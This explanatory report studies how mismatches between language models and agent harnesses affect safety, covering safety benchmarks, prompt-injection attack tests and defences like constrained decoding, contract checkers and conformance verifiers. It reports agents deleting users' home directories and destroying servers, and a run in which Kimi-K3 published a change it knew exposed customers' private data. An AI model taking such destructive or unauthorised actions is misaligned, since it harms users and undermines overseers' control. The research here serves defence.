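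The cause was also less certain than the explanation suggests. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, developer Joey Kudish says that a sub-agent received an incorrect or incomplete file path and began deleting files from his home directory. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a similar deletion on investor Matt Shumer's Mac, where a sub-agent reportedly expanded HOME wrongly. The fault is the model's if the main agent's model wrote a bad file path, but it lies in the execution path if the harness lost part of the file path during the hand-off. The public accounts do not include the messages that would show which happened.

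Responsibility also depends on who combined the components. OpenAI trains the Codex models and maintains the Codex harness, so it can act on the conclusion that "the model must improve". LangChain's developers can't retrain most of the models that their users connect. Whoever pairs a framework with an unfamiliar model is then the only one who knows about the combination, so they have to test it. OpenAI warns that developers moving to GPT-5.3-Codex with prompts and tools suited to a third-party model should expect to make more significant changes than those who already have a working Codex setup.

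### What issue reports cannot show

A bug report is evidence that a failure can happen, but not of how often it does. If people use an agent *N* times, a share *f* of those uses fails in a certain way, and researchers collect a share *d* of those failures, the collection contains *N* × *f* × *d* cases. Chen and colleagues know this product but not *N*, *f* or *d*, so they cannot calculate the failure rate.

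The value of *d* surely differs between symptoms. A crash is easy to notice, but a silent error enters the collection only if a user discovers the wrong result, traces it to the agent and attracts enough discussion. The collection has 1.5 silent errors for every crash. If a crash were ten times as likely to be included, the real ratio of silent errors to crashes would be about 15 to 1. The same problem affects comparisons between projects. Crashes make up 37 of LangChain's 47 bugs and 2 of Codex's 82, but the projects have different users and had different discussion thresholds, so this doesn't show that LangChain crashes more often per use.

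Reports are also weak evidence of causes. The researchers inferred each trigger from what users and developers wrote. After a shared pilot on 5 percent of the reports, they divided the rest between them. Users rarely see what each component received. For the same reason, people and models who read only an agent's log tend to blame the model for faults in the execution path.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns harm, because the symptom categories describe what the user sees rather than how much damage results. A silent error may be a poor summary or a lost day's work, and either counts as one of the 108. In a separate report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger claims that an agent running gpt-6-sol caused a loss of more than $10,000. The claim may well be true, but confirming it would require evidence of the loss, and attributing the loss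 to a mismatch would require the emitted call and the command that finally ran. Users often don't have these records. The user who lost months of project work to an outdated copy had to ask whether OpenAI still had the session's logs.

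## How much safety changes when the harness or the model is swapped

Bug reports rarely establish whether the model or the harness caused a failure. An experiment can separate the two by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Several studies from 2026 did this and counted unsafe actions. In some, the same model did several times as much harm in one harness as in another. But changing the harness changes much more than the interface contract, so these results are only indirect evidence about mismatches.

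### What the experiments counted

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding harnesses, 51 combinations in total. Each of its 212 risk tasks is a piece of software work in which the agent could do one specific kind of harm, such as leaking private data, deleting protected files or switching off a security check. After each run, a program inspects the files, the logs and any code the agent delivered to determine whether the harm occurred. The agent attempts each task four times, and the task counts as harmful if any run does harm. By this strict standard, 55 percent of tasks across all combinations counted as harmful, compared with 46 percent of single runs.

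Every risk task has a harmless twin that requires much the same work. A task counts toward an agent's harm rate only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts, so an agent can't score well just by being unable to do the work.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used 128 cases in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful during an ordinary task. It tested six models in three general-purpose harnesses, OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot, but not in every combination. GPT-5.4 judged from the record of each run whether the attacker had succeeded, and agreed with programmed checks in 89.7 percent of 360 sampled runs. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 328 cases of attacks that take effect in a later task, and counted an attack as successful only when a check confirmed the violation.

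In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 tasks based on ordinary requests. They counted a violation whenever an agent used a tool, opened a resource or shared information without permission. The resulting adherence score is at most 1 and falls as violations become more frequent or more serious. It measures something broader than harm, because many violations do no damage.

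### One model in different harnesses

Each row gives the model whose result changed most between two harnesses on that benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Measure | Safer harness | Less safe harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessRisk | GLM-5.2 | Successful attacks | Nanobot, 12.6% | OpenClaw, 54.7% |
| V3AST-Bench | GLM-5.3 | Tasks with harm | Mini-SWE-agent, 28.4% | Codex, 77.0% |
| HarnessSafe | GPT-5.6-Sol | Successful attacks | Codex, 4.0% | Claude Code, 16.9% |
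| HarnessAudit-Bench | GPT-5.4 | Adherence score | OpenClaw, 0.53 | Codex, 0.34 |

Lack of ability doesn't explain the two largest differences. GLM-5.2 completed 92.9 percent of the ordinary tasks in Nanobot and 95.3 percent in OpenClaw, and GLM-5.3 passed 96.2 percent of the harmless twins in both its harnesses.

No harness is consistently the safest. Codex is the less safe harness for GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.4 but the safer one for GPT-5.6-Sol. Using the model maker's own harness doesn't consistently improve safety either. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adhered to their permissions better in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 did worse in Codex. They attribute the GPT-5.4 result to the model taking more actions in Codex, since violations increased with the number of actions.

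Changing the harness can also change which model is safest. Among the four models that Bai and colleagues ran in all three harnesses, MiniMax M3 resisted attacks best in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 did best in Nanobot.

However, the table is a selection of extreme cases. GLM-5.3 was an outlier in V3AST-Bench, where the harm rate of each of the other ten models differed by only 6 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst harness.

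### Different models in one harness

Changing the model usually affected safety more than changing the harness. Within each of the five harnesses in V3AST-Bench, the harm rates of the best and worst models were 66 to 78 points apart. In HarnessSafe's tests of Claude Code, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 1.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.3 percent with MiniMax M2.5.

Some of this range comes from small or older models, but equally capable models also differed widely. In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2 percent of the twins, yet Qwen did harm on 24.3 percent of the eligible risk tasks and GPT on 63.6 percent. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8 each passed 92 percent of the twins, but the harm rate was 52.8 percent for Opus 4.6 and 20.9 percent for Opus 4.8.

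### Small effects on task success

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, studied task success instead of safety and found much smaller effects. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most harness comparisons lack.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed 13 percent of outcomes, the same as repeating the run. Changing the model changed 26 percent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses. The harness often had a larger effect on cost, which differed three- to fourfold for one model.

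Single runs could mislead even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best and worst harnesses differed by at most 0.2 points in the first run. In a repeat run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

One exception looks like a mismatch over stop conditions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks than the other two harnesses. In 34 of its runs, the model's response reached the output limit and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue; 33 of those runs failed. Responses were also cut off in 52 Claude Code runs, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit. With a higher limit, OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, though the increase could be due to chance.

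These findings are compatible with the large safety differences. Repeating the experiment changed a model's overall harm rate in V3AST-Bench by about one point, far less than the 49-point difference between GLM-5.3's results in Mini-SWE-agent and Codex. Small differences in safety scores still deserve the suspicion that Liu and Han apply to task scores. Task success and safety can also diverge, because testing whether the repaired software works doesn't check what else the agent did while repairing it.

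### Acting too early or not acting

Even when the success rate is stable, the set of failures can change greatly. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents established the necessary facts before taking a consequential action. For example, before refunding a customer for a duplicate charge, an agent should identify the charge and confirm that it is a duplicate. A refund without these checks counts as a failure even if it turns out to be correct.

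They ran five models, each in a harness associated with its developer and in a simple shared harness built with a toolkit called Inspect. The tools and the model's settings stayed the same, so this comparison is cleaner than most. On 131 cases that called for exactly one action, GLM-5.2 had these results:

| Result | ZCode | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before establishing the facts | 66% | 29% |
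| Took no action | 1% | 37% |
| All failures, including other kinds | 68% | 69% |

The overall failure rate barely changed, but the change in the type of failure matters for safety. Someone can still issue a refund that the agent withheld, but money sent to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. Inspect was therefore probably the safer harness for these cases, though it could be the less safe one if the missing action were a backup or a cancellation.

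GLM-5.2's shift was unusually large. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, acted too early about equally often in both harnesses. Across all 570 interactive cases, the developer's own harness lowered GLM-5.2's success rate by 6.8 points and raised DeepSeek's by 4.4, while the differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen could be due to chance. When Lin and colleagues withheld a decisive record, DeepSeek's rate of action fell by 45 points in both harnesses.

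### What changes along with the harness

The main weakness of this evidence is that replacing a harness usually replaces its prompts, tools, permissions, limits and message formats all at once. These are some of the differences behind GLM-5.3's harm rates of 28.4 and 77.0 percent:

| | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to persist | None | Keep going until the request is completely resolved |
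| Tools | A shell | Codex's own tools, including one for applying patches |
| Temperature (how random the output is) | 0 | Left to the provider |
| Study's limit on model calls | 40 on most tasks | None |

Any of these could affect how often the agent does harm. The comparison in HarnessRisk has a similar problem. OpenClaw ran on its lowest thinking setting, while the other settings stayed at the providers' defaults, so GLM-5.2 may have done worse in OpenClaw partly because it reasoned less. Bai and colleagues describe their results as comparisons of deployed configurations, not estimates of the harness's own effect.

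Feng and colleagues disabled the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex so that the agents could work without human approval. The resulting harm rates therefore don't show how much harm those checks would have prevented.

Their records do suggest how a prompt can affect a model's behaviour. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a change the user had requested would expose customers' private data, and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the approval policy, set to "never", and the instruction to work autonomously did not let it stop and ask, so it made the change and published the result. In another run of the same task, it interpreted the instruction as leaving its safety judgment intact, and stopped.

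The first run doesn't seem to be a contract mismatch, because the same model interpreted its instructions in two ways and so had no settled convention for the harness to conflict with. This holds even though an approval policy of "never" can mean that the harness won't ask anyone for permission. The prompt also can't account for much of Kimi-K3's overall result, since the model's harm rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent.

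Feng and colleagues found a contract mismatch in pairings they then left out of the main experiment. Claude returns its reasoning with a signature that proves where it came from. Codex kept the reasoning but discarded the signature, so the software translating between the two APIs removed the unsigned reasoning. GPT models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks alongside a readable summary. Claude Code sent back the summaries but none of the 12 encrypted blocks the researchers looked for. In both cases, the conversation continued without the model's earlier reasoning.

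HarnessSafe includes one of these pairings. GPT-5.6-Sol, the model with the largest difference on that benchmark, was less safe in Claude Code than in Codex. Lost reasoning may explain part of this difference, but Zhang and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Code, which may have handled reasoning differently. The prompts and tools also changed.

### Varying one clause at a time

To isolate the contract, researchers would have to keep the model, tasks, tools, prompts, permissions and settings fixed and change a single clause. The five clauses introduced earlier suggest these comparisons:

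| Clause | Conditions to compare | Possible unsafe result |
|---|---|---|
| Call format | A parser that keeps every call, or only the first | A private folder stays public because the second call never ran |
| End of turn | A truncated output labelled as truncated, or as finished | The harness runs half a command |
| Roles and history | Earlier reasoning returned, or removed | The model takes an action it had already rejected |
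| Meaning of arguments | An editor that changes the first match, or every match | The edit damages unrelated entries |
| Results | A file's text in a tool message, or in a user message | The model obeys text in the file as if the user had written it |

After each run, a program would check for harm the same way as in V3AST-Bench. The harness would also have to save both the call the model emitted and the action that ran. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether harm came from the model's original call or from a change to it.

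Even this design might confuse a mismatch with a convention that is simply worse for every model. Testing two models trained on different conventions would separate the two. Let model A's own convention be *a* and model B's be *b*, and let *h*(A, *b*) be the harm rate of model A under convention *b*. The mismatch effect is then

*M* = ½ [*h*(A, *b*) + *h*(B, *a*) − *h*(A, *a*) − *h*(B, *b*)]

*M* is positive only if the models' harm rates are higher, on average, under each other's conventions than under their own. If model A's rate rises from 10 percent under its own convention, *a*, to 18 percent under *b*, and model B's rises from 12 percent under its own convention, *b*, to 16 percent under *a*, *M* is 6 points. If *b* instead raises both models' rates by 5 points compared with *a*, A's rate is 5 points higher under the other model's convention and B's is 5 points lower, so *M* is zero.

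Parts of this experiment have already been done. Wang and Sang changed only the parser, but they measured calls and task success, not harm. Zhang and colleagues kept the model and harness fixed and removed one element of an attack at a time. In the 279 cases they could test in every condition, this reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 percent to between 0 and 2.5 percent. The same method would work for the clauses of a contract.

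The lost reasoning may be the easiest mismatch to test first. Feng and colleagues confirmed that an intermediary program can store Claude's reasoning state and restore it when Codex sends the next request. Running Claude in Codex on the same risk tasks, with and without this program, would change one clause of the interface contract while keeping the prompts and tools the same.

The experiment would need many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks are too few to reliably detect a difference between two harnesses, while 445 tasks can detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. A single clause may have a smaller effect. Researchers could use fewer tasks by selecting ones in which the clause is likely to matter, but the result would show that a mismatch can cause harm, not how often it does in ordinary use.

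### When missing calls look like safety

Safety tests can also overstate safety. If the parser misses a model's calls, the agent takes no actions, so a test that counts only harmful actions records none. Qwen2.5-Coder would have received a perfect score on such a test with its documented parser, which recognised none of 200 first requests.

When a parser drops some of a model's tool calls, the model can rank as safer than a less dangerous one. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts reach the tools, a share *h* of those do harm, and the lost attempts would have been equally dangerous. The measured harm rate is then *p* × *h*. If a model does harm in 40 percent of the attempts that get through, but the parser drops 60 percent of its attempts, its measured rate is 0.4 × 40 = 16 percent. A model with a working parser and a true rate of 20 percent looks worse, although it is half as dangerous.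 If an operator chooses the first model on this evidence and later fixes the parser, its harm rate will rise to 40 percent.

The twins in V3AST-Bench protect against most of this error. A model whose calls never reach the tools fails every twin, which leaves no tasks for calculating a harm rate. The protection is weaker if calls get lost only in the risk tasks. For example, a model that reasons longer when it detects a danger might reach the output limit before it finishes its call. It could then pass the twin and still appear to avoid the harm.

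Zhang and colleagues report unfinished workflows separately and never count them as safe. When the right decision is not to act, Lin and colleagues count inaction as a success only if the agent first carries out the investigation that justifies it.

Bai and colleagues exclude empty responses and crashed runs, but an unparsed call would pass this filter because it arrives as ordinary text. They acknowledge that a low rate of successful attacks may mean that the agent never reached the relevant tool. GLM-5.2 completed nearly all ordinary tasks in Nanobot, so most of its calls must have worked there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is harder to judge because both of its rates were lower in Nanobot than in OpenClaw. Attacks on it succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent in OpenClaw, and its completion rate for ordinary tasks was 80 percent, compared with 94.5 percent.

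Lost calls could also have contributed to GLM-5.2's inaction in Inspect, where it took no action in 37 percent of the single-action cases. They were probably not the main cause, since only 1 of its 99 interactive outputs was invalid in a related test that asked for a decision in a fixed format. Comparing the calls the model wrote with the calls that ran would show whether lost calls contributed.

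## Methods that check the contract

Developers can compare the calls a model emits with the calls the harness executes, but only after the model has written something. They can also restrict what the model writes, test a model before deploying it, and check each call just before a tool runs. These methods rely on different evidence, so a call can pass several of them and still do the wrong thing.

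### Constrained decoding

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software picks the next token accordingly. Constrained decoding adds a completion engine to this loop. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes it, the engine tests whether the output so far, extended by each candidate token, could still satisfy the constraint. Tokens that fail get a probability of zero. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the original probability of token *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

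*q<sub>i</sub>* = *m<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> *m<sub>j</sub>p<sub>j</sub>*

Suppose a model is about to name a tool, and each name is a single token. It assigns a probability of 60 percent to delete_folder, 30 percent to read_file and 10 percent to list_folder. If the harness has withdrawn delete_folder, the probability of read_file rises to 75 percent and that of list_folder to 25 percent. The model can't write the forbidden name, but it will call a tool that it originally rated less likely than delete_folder.

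*ChopChop* (2025) defines constrained decoding as sound if every output satisfies the constraint, and complete if every output that satisfies the constraint remains possible. A grammar that puts the fields of a JSON object in one fixed order is sound with respect to the schema but not complete, because JSON allows any order. *The Benchmark Gap*, by Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, warns that requiring a fixed order breaks models that write valid JSON in another order.

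Constrained decoding prevents most errors of form, including undeclared tool names, missing arguments and values of the wrong type. A strict schema of this kind stopped Llama-3.1-8B from calling the function it was supposed to write. Constrained decoding can also enforce rules about when a turn ends. Kimi K2.5 occasionally produced an end token while it was still planning a required tool call, so the response ended without the call. Fireworks now blocks that token during the reasoning phase of requests that require a tool call.

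A JSON constraint slows current software modestly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that it reduced vLLM's throughput by 5 to 21 percent. The loss of accuracy varied much more between models, from 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A constraint can itself cause a contract mismatch. Many harnesses request the final answer in JSON so that another program can read it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) tested six open-weight models on tasks that required outside information, with five runs per condition. With tools alone, the models called a tool in every session. With both tools and a schema for the answer switched on, they never called one, even when an API setting required a tool call.

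The researchers traced the cause in SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM. The schema applied to the whole output, so the output had to begin with a JSON brace. Qwen's tool-call tag begins with an angle bracket, so the completion engine blocked it. Further training didn't help, because the engine changes the probabilities after the model has computed them.

No component reported an error, and the answers usually fitted the schema. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists, while Qwen3.5-122B filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results". If the task had been to check a company for legal risks, a reader could have mistaken the invented answer for a completed check. The fix was to let the model call its tools without the schema, then request the final answer with the schema and without tools. This restored tool calls in every session but required an extra request to the model.

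Constraints can also make a model act when it should do nothing. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean on questions with ten candidate tools. For half of the questions, no tool was suitable and the right answer was "None". Compared with free generation, restricting the output to the ten names or "None" made the models worse at declining in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, with no clear improvement in the other two. When a suitable tool existed, the restriction helped every model choose it.

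Lee also examined 698 cases in which the restriction turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". In 545 of them, the original output contained no readable answer. The restriction mostly repaired unreadable output, so these gains are weak evidence that it improves a model's judgement.

*AGDecode* (2026) notes that grammars of this kind can't express requirements that involve context or meaning. Some newer methods can, but they are much more complex and slower.

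### Schema validation

A harness can check a call against the same schema after the parser has read it. This requires no control over generation, so it also works with closed models. If an argument is missing or has the wrong type, the harness can refuse the call and return an error that helps the model correct the call.

Validation only checks parsed calls, so it can't detect a call that the parser missed. It also accepts any omission that the schema allows. In the earlier example of a tool that deletes all records when it receives no filter, the damaged call would pass if the schema made the filter optional.

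A valid format reveals little about whether a call is right. Verma ran three models on BFCL tasks and used a checker that compared each call with the expected function and arguments, without running it:

| Model | Valid format | Correct call | Correct call with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

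Every call from Llama and Mistral had a valid format, yet nearly half were wrong. Constrained decoding improved only Qwen's result, probably by fixing the format of calls that were otherwise correct. A call can also fit its schema but be unnecessary. On separate requests for which no tool was suitable, Mistral correctly declined only 46 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for Llama and 91.5 percent for Qwen.

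The experiment itself contained a contract mismatch. A fourth model wrote its calls in a format that the parser couldn't read, so the parser treated most of them as invalid. The model scored 97.5 percent for declining to call tools because the checker counted unread calls as no calls. Verma recognised the problem and excluded the model from the comparison.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

A conformance test can find this kind of failure before an agent does real work. Moonshot AI publishes one for companies that host its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users couldn't distinguish a weak model from a faulty installation, and that many poor benchmark scores came from wrong generation settings. The current version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, first checks that the host enforces the right settings. It then runs two tests of image input and one each of long mathematical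 answers, tool calls and coding. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

The tool-call test comes from the older Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares each stop reason with the one that Moonshot's own API returned. A true positive (TP) is a request on which both called a tool. A false positive (FP) is one on which only the host did, and a false negative (FN) is one on which only the official API did. Three scores follow:

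- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the host's calls that match a call by the official API.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the official API's calls that the host also made.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

The vLLM run after the template corrections provides real numbers. It produced 1,325 tool calls. The official API produced 1,274 in the reference run, and the scores that vLLM published imply that both called a tool on 1,086 requests:

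- Precision = 1,086 / 1,325 = 82.0 percent
- Recall = 1,086 / 1,274 = 85.2 percent
- F1 = 2 × 0.820 × 0.852 / (0.820 + 0.852) = 83.6 percent

Schema accuracy, a separate score, is the share of the host's tool calls that fit the schemas in the request. It doesn't involve the official API's answers. In this run, 1,007 of the 1,325 calls (76.0 percent) fit.

Moonshot's results from November 2025 show why the test needs both scores:

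| Host of Kimi K2 0905 | Tool calls | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 1,325 | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Groq's calls all fitted their schemas, but judging by the figures, it omitted about 470 calls that the official API made and added about 240 others. vLLM called tools on much the same requests as the official API, but almost a quarter of its calls were invalid.

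Moonshot accepts an F1 above 80 percent for this model. It can't demand 100 percent, because the model's output is partly random and the official API's answers matched its own earlier ones with an F1 of only 84 percent. This tolerance can hide a fault. If a host behaved exactly like the official API but lost 9 percent of its calls at random, its expected F1 would still be about 80 percent.

### Why agreement is not correctness

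Moonshot describes recall in terms of calls that "should have been triggered", but the only evidence of what should have happened is what the official API did. If the official API wrongly deletes a file, a host that does the same gets a true positive, while a host that rightly declines gets a false negative. Swapping the two systems would exchange precision and recall and leave F1 unchanged, so F1 can't show which system made the better decisions. A similar test, *agent vendor verifier*, sets the baseline company's F1 to 1.0.

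The reference data also contain errors. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an independent version of the test, repairs a few earlier assistant messages whose tool calls contain malformed JSON. EvalScope has kept the official API's tool calls so that later versions can compare their contents, but the current F1 score measures only whether the host and the official API agree on when to call a tool. They would count as agreeing even if the official API called a tool to read a folder and the host called one to delete it.

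Despite these limits, the test is well suited to detecting several of the mismatches described earlier. A parser that misses calls lowers recall. A host that labels tool calls as finished answers also lowers recall, because the test reads the stop reason.

The verifier for Kimi K2.5 can still miss faults that depend on the conversation or the load. Fireworks matched the official API's results on it, but also describes problems that the benchmarks don't show. When a harness sent back an earlier message with an empty reasoning field, the template printed the word "none" into the prompt. Under heavy load, a misconfigured gateway returned empty responses with a success code, so harnesses didn't retry. Fireworks also saw unstable output when K2.5 combined reasoning with tool calls, and notes that the verifier's tool-call test runs without reasoning.

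### Conformance of the tool protocol

MCP, the protocol that connects harnesses to tool servers, also has conformance tests. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the official Python and TypeScript libraries, which many MCP programs use to validate messages. Both libraries passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, but the study confirmed 13 places in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript library where the code did not enforce a rule in the specification.

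In one case, the specification requires a number between 0 and 1, but the Python library accepted 1,001. The official suite tests running programs from outside, so it covers only the inputs it sends. The library on the testing side may prevent the suite from constructing the invalid message that would expose the gap. Such gaps also spread to programs that use the libraries. Sun and colleagues sent two malformed web addresses to 32 public servers, with permission, and all 32 accepted both.

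MCP also has rules that can't be enforced by checking each message on its own. For example, a client may announce at the start of a session that it can show the user a form but can't open a web address for the user's input. The server must then not ask it to open one. Such a request can still fit the schema, so a checker can detect the violation only if it remembers what the client announced.

### Consumer-driven contract tests

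In consumer-driven contract testing, the developers of a program that calls a service write down example requests and the parts of each reply that the program relies on. The service's developers run these examples before releasing a new version. Pact is a common tool for this. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) lists it among the pre-deployment checks that can inform contracts for an agent's tools but do not check individual calls.

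The same approach could work between a harness and a model. The harness's developers could publish a set of test conversations and the properties each reply must have, such as "exactly one call to read_file, with the stop reason for a tool call". Whoever serves the model would run the tests before each update. Since a model's replies vary, each conversation would need repeated runs and a minimum pass rate. This approach would avoid the main weakness of the Kimi test, because the standard would come from the harness's requirements rather than another API's behaviour.

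### ToolContractGate

Gupta's method, ToolContractGate, checks tool calls while the agent is working. Each tool has a contract that specifies its name, accepted versions, required permissions, argument schema, size limit and strongest permitted side effect. The contract also states whether the call needs confirmation and contains a digital fingerprint of the approved API description. Ten checks compare a call with its contract, and the most serious violation determines the decision: allow, warn, hold for review or block.

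Gupta tested ToolContractGate on 45 synthetic cases. Of these, 35 were unsafe, with faults such as outdated versions, missing permissions and a contract for one tool attached to a call for another. ToolContractGate flagged all 35 and allowed the ten safe cases. It blocked 29 of the unsafe calls and held three for review. The other three exceeded the size limit and received only a warning, which lets the call run. Schema validation alone flagged 8 of the 35.

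These results confirm that the checks work as designed, but they don't show how many real mismatches the method would catch, because Gupta constructed the cases to exercise the checks. Several checks also depend on the request's own declarations. If the request doesn't declare a side effect, ToolContractGate skips the side-effect comparison, and a field marked "confirmed" doesn't prove that a person approved anything. A call also passes if the tool's code starts writing records but its name, schema and "read-only" label stay the same.

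ToolContractGate only returns a decision, so the harness has to enforce it. The service returns an HTTP success code even when the decision is to block a call, and puts the decision in the response body. A harness that checked only the success code would run every call that should have been blocked, so the safety check would fail because of a contract mismatch between the harness and ToolContractGate.

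### Contracts over sequences of calls

Some actions are wrong only because of what came before. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks rules over a whole sequence of tool calls. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service returns valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Like Meyer's preconditions and postconditions, this division shows which side broke the contract.

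ContrAgent writes contracts in temporal logic. The rule that a refund requires an earlier policy check looks like this:

(¬refund **U** check) ∨ **G** ¬refund

The symbol ¬ means "not", **U** means "until" and **G** means "always". Under the formula, the agent either makes no refund until it has made a check, or never makes a refund. Software translates the formula into a small state machine that advances with each call. If the agent proposes a refund before any check, no later action could satisfy the rule, so ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs and tells the model what to do first. Other contracts can limit amounts. In one example with a $42 limit, ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even though the agent has obtained approval.

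A rule that requires something to happen later is harder to enforce. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation email at some point after every refund. No single call breaks this rule, because the agent can still send the email until the session ends. ContrAgent can remind the model at the end of the session and record a violation if the email is still missing, but by then the refund has already happened.

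ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the model if the result violates an assumption, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. If the tool charged a credit card, the charge remains. If the model receives only a generic error, it might charge the card again, so the message to the model should state that the charge may have gone through.

On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with written instructions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

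| Setup | Completed permitted tasks | Correctly blocked forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker Gemini model, the written procedure blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. ContrAgent stores its rules outside the conversation, so they can't be left out of a summary the way agents' instructions were during compaction.

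But ContrAgent enforces only the rules that someone has written. Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to recorded unsafe runs from 23 models and detected about 75 percent of the runs. Nearly all of the misses occurred because the contracts lacked a necessary rule. ContrAgent also relies on the harness to report every event accurately.

### Offering only the tools that are legal now

Typestate and session types are related methods from programming languages. Under typestate, an object allows different operations in different states, so a program can't read from a file it has closed. Session types specify the order of messages between programs. A compiler can check programs in advance, but it can't check a language model, so *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces such a protocol while the agent runs.

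On each turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state. In Sikaroudi's airline customer service test, the tools that change bookings appear only after the customer's latest message contains "yes" or a close variant. If the model calls a hidden tool, Concordat rejects the call before it has any effect.

Simulated customers pressured the agents by writing "just do it and stop asking" when first asked to confirm. With GPT-4.1, the standard agent changed a booking without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it did so in 29 of 128 runs. The Concordat agent never did, and its task success did not differ significantly from the standard agent's. In one set of runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks under τ-bench's own scoring because the final booking was correct.

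Concordat's perfect result follows partly from the design, because Sikaroudi used the same test for "yes" to unlock the tools and to count violations. The test is also crude and would accept "yes, but not that one". With cooperative customers, the standard agent broke no confirmation rules either, so the experiment doesn't estimate how common the problem is in practice.

Changing the list of tools between turns created a new mismatch. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi added an explanation to the system prompt and now ends each tool result with the currently allowed actions.

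### Comparing the executed action with the emitted call

A call that passes every earlier check can still change before it reaches the program. The method in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* detects such changes by comparing the action at each step of the execution path with the emitted call. For a tool with structured arguments, it compares the values the tool receives with those in the emitted call.

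The comparison catches changes that schema validation can't, such as lost quotation marks and merged backslashes. If done after execution, it can only reveal the damage. To prevent damage, the harness must determine what the program would receive before starting it, or use a safer channel, as INTACT does. The researchers also save the model's replies to replay a run without the model. A harness developer could use such recordings to test whether an update changes how the harness executes old calls.

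The harness also has to save the raw output to find calls that the parser missed. If that output contains two apparent calls and only one ran, someone should investigate, because the parser may have missed the other. The call that didn't run could also be an example in the model's explanation.

The comparison can't detect a bad call that runs exactly as written, such as a mistaken command to delete the user's home directory.

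### A valid path to the wrong folder

Suppose Ana asks an agent to remove old build files from her website. The agent is working in `/home/ana/project/site`, and it writes this call:

```json
{"name": "delete_folder", "arguments": {"path": "build"}}
```

The model gives the path relative to its working folder, but the tool resolves it from the project folder, as read_file did, and deletes `/home/ana/project/build`, which contains the only copies of earlier releases. Both folders exist, so the tool reports success.

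Constrained decoding and schema validation both allow the call because the tool exists and the path is a string. Even a constraint that listed every real folder in the project would allow "build". A stricter schema could remove this particular mismatch by requiring a full path, which would identify the folder. But a model that had confused the two folders could still write the wrong full path, and no rule about the form of a path can detect that.

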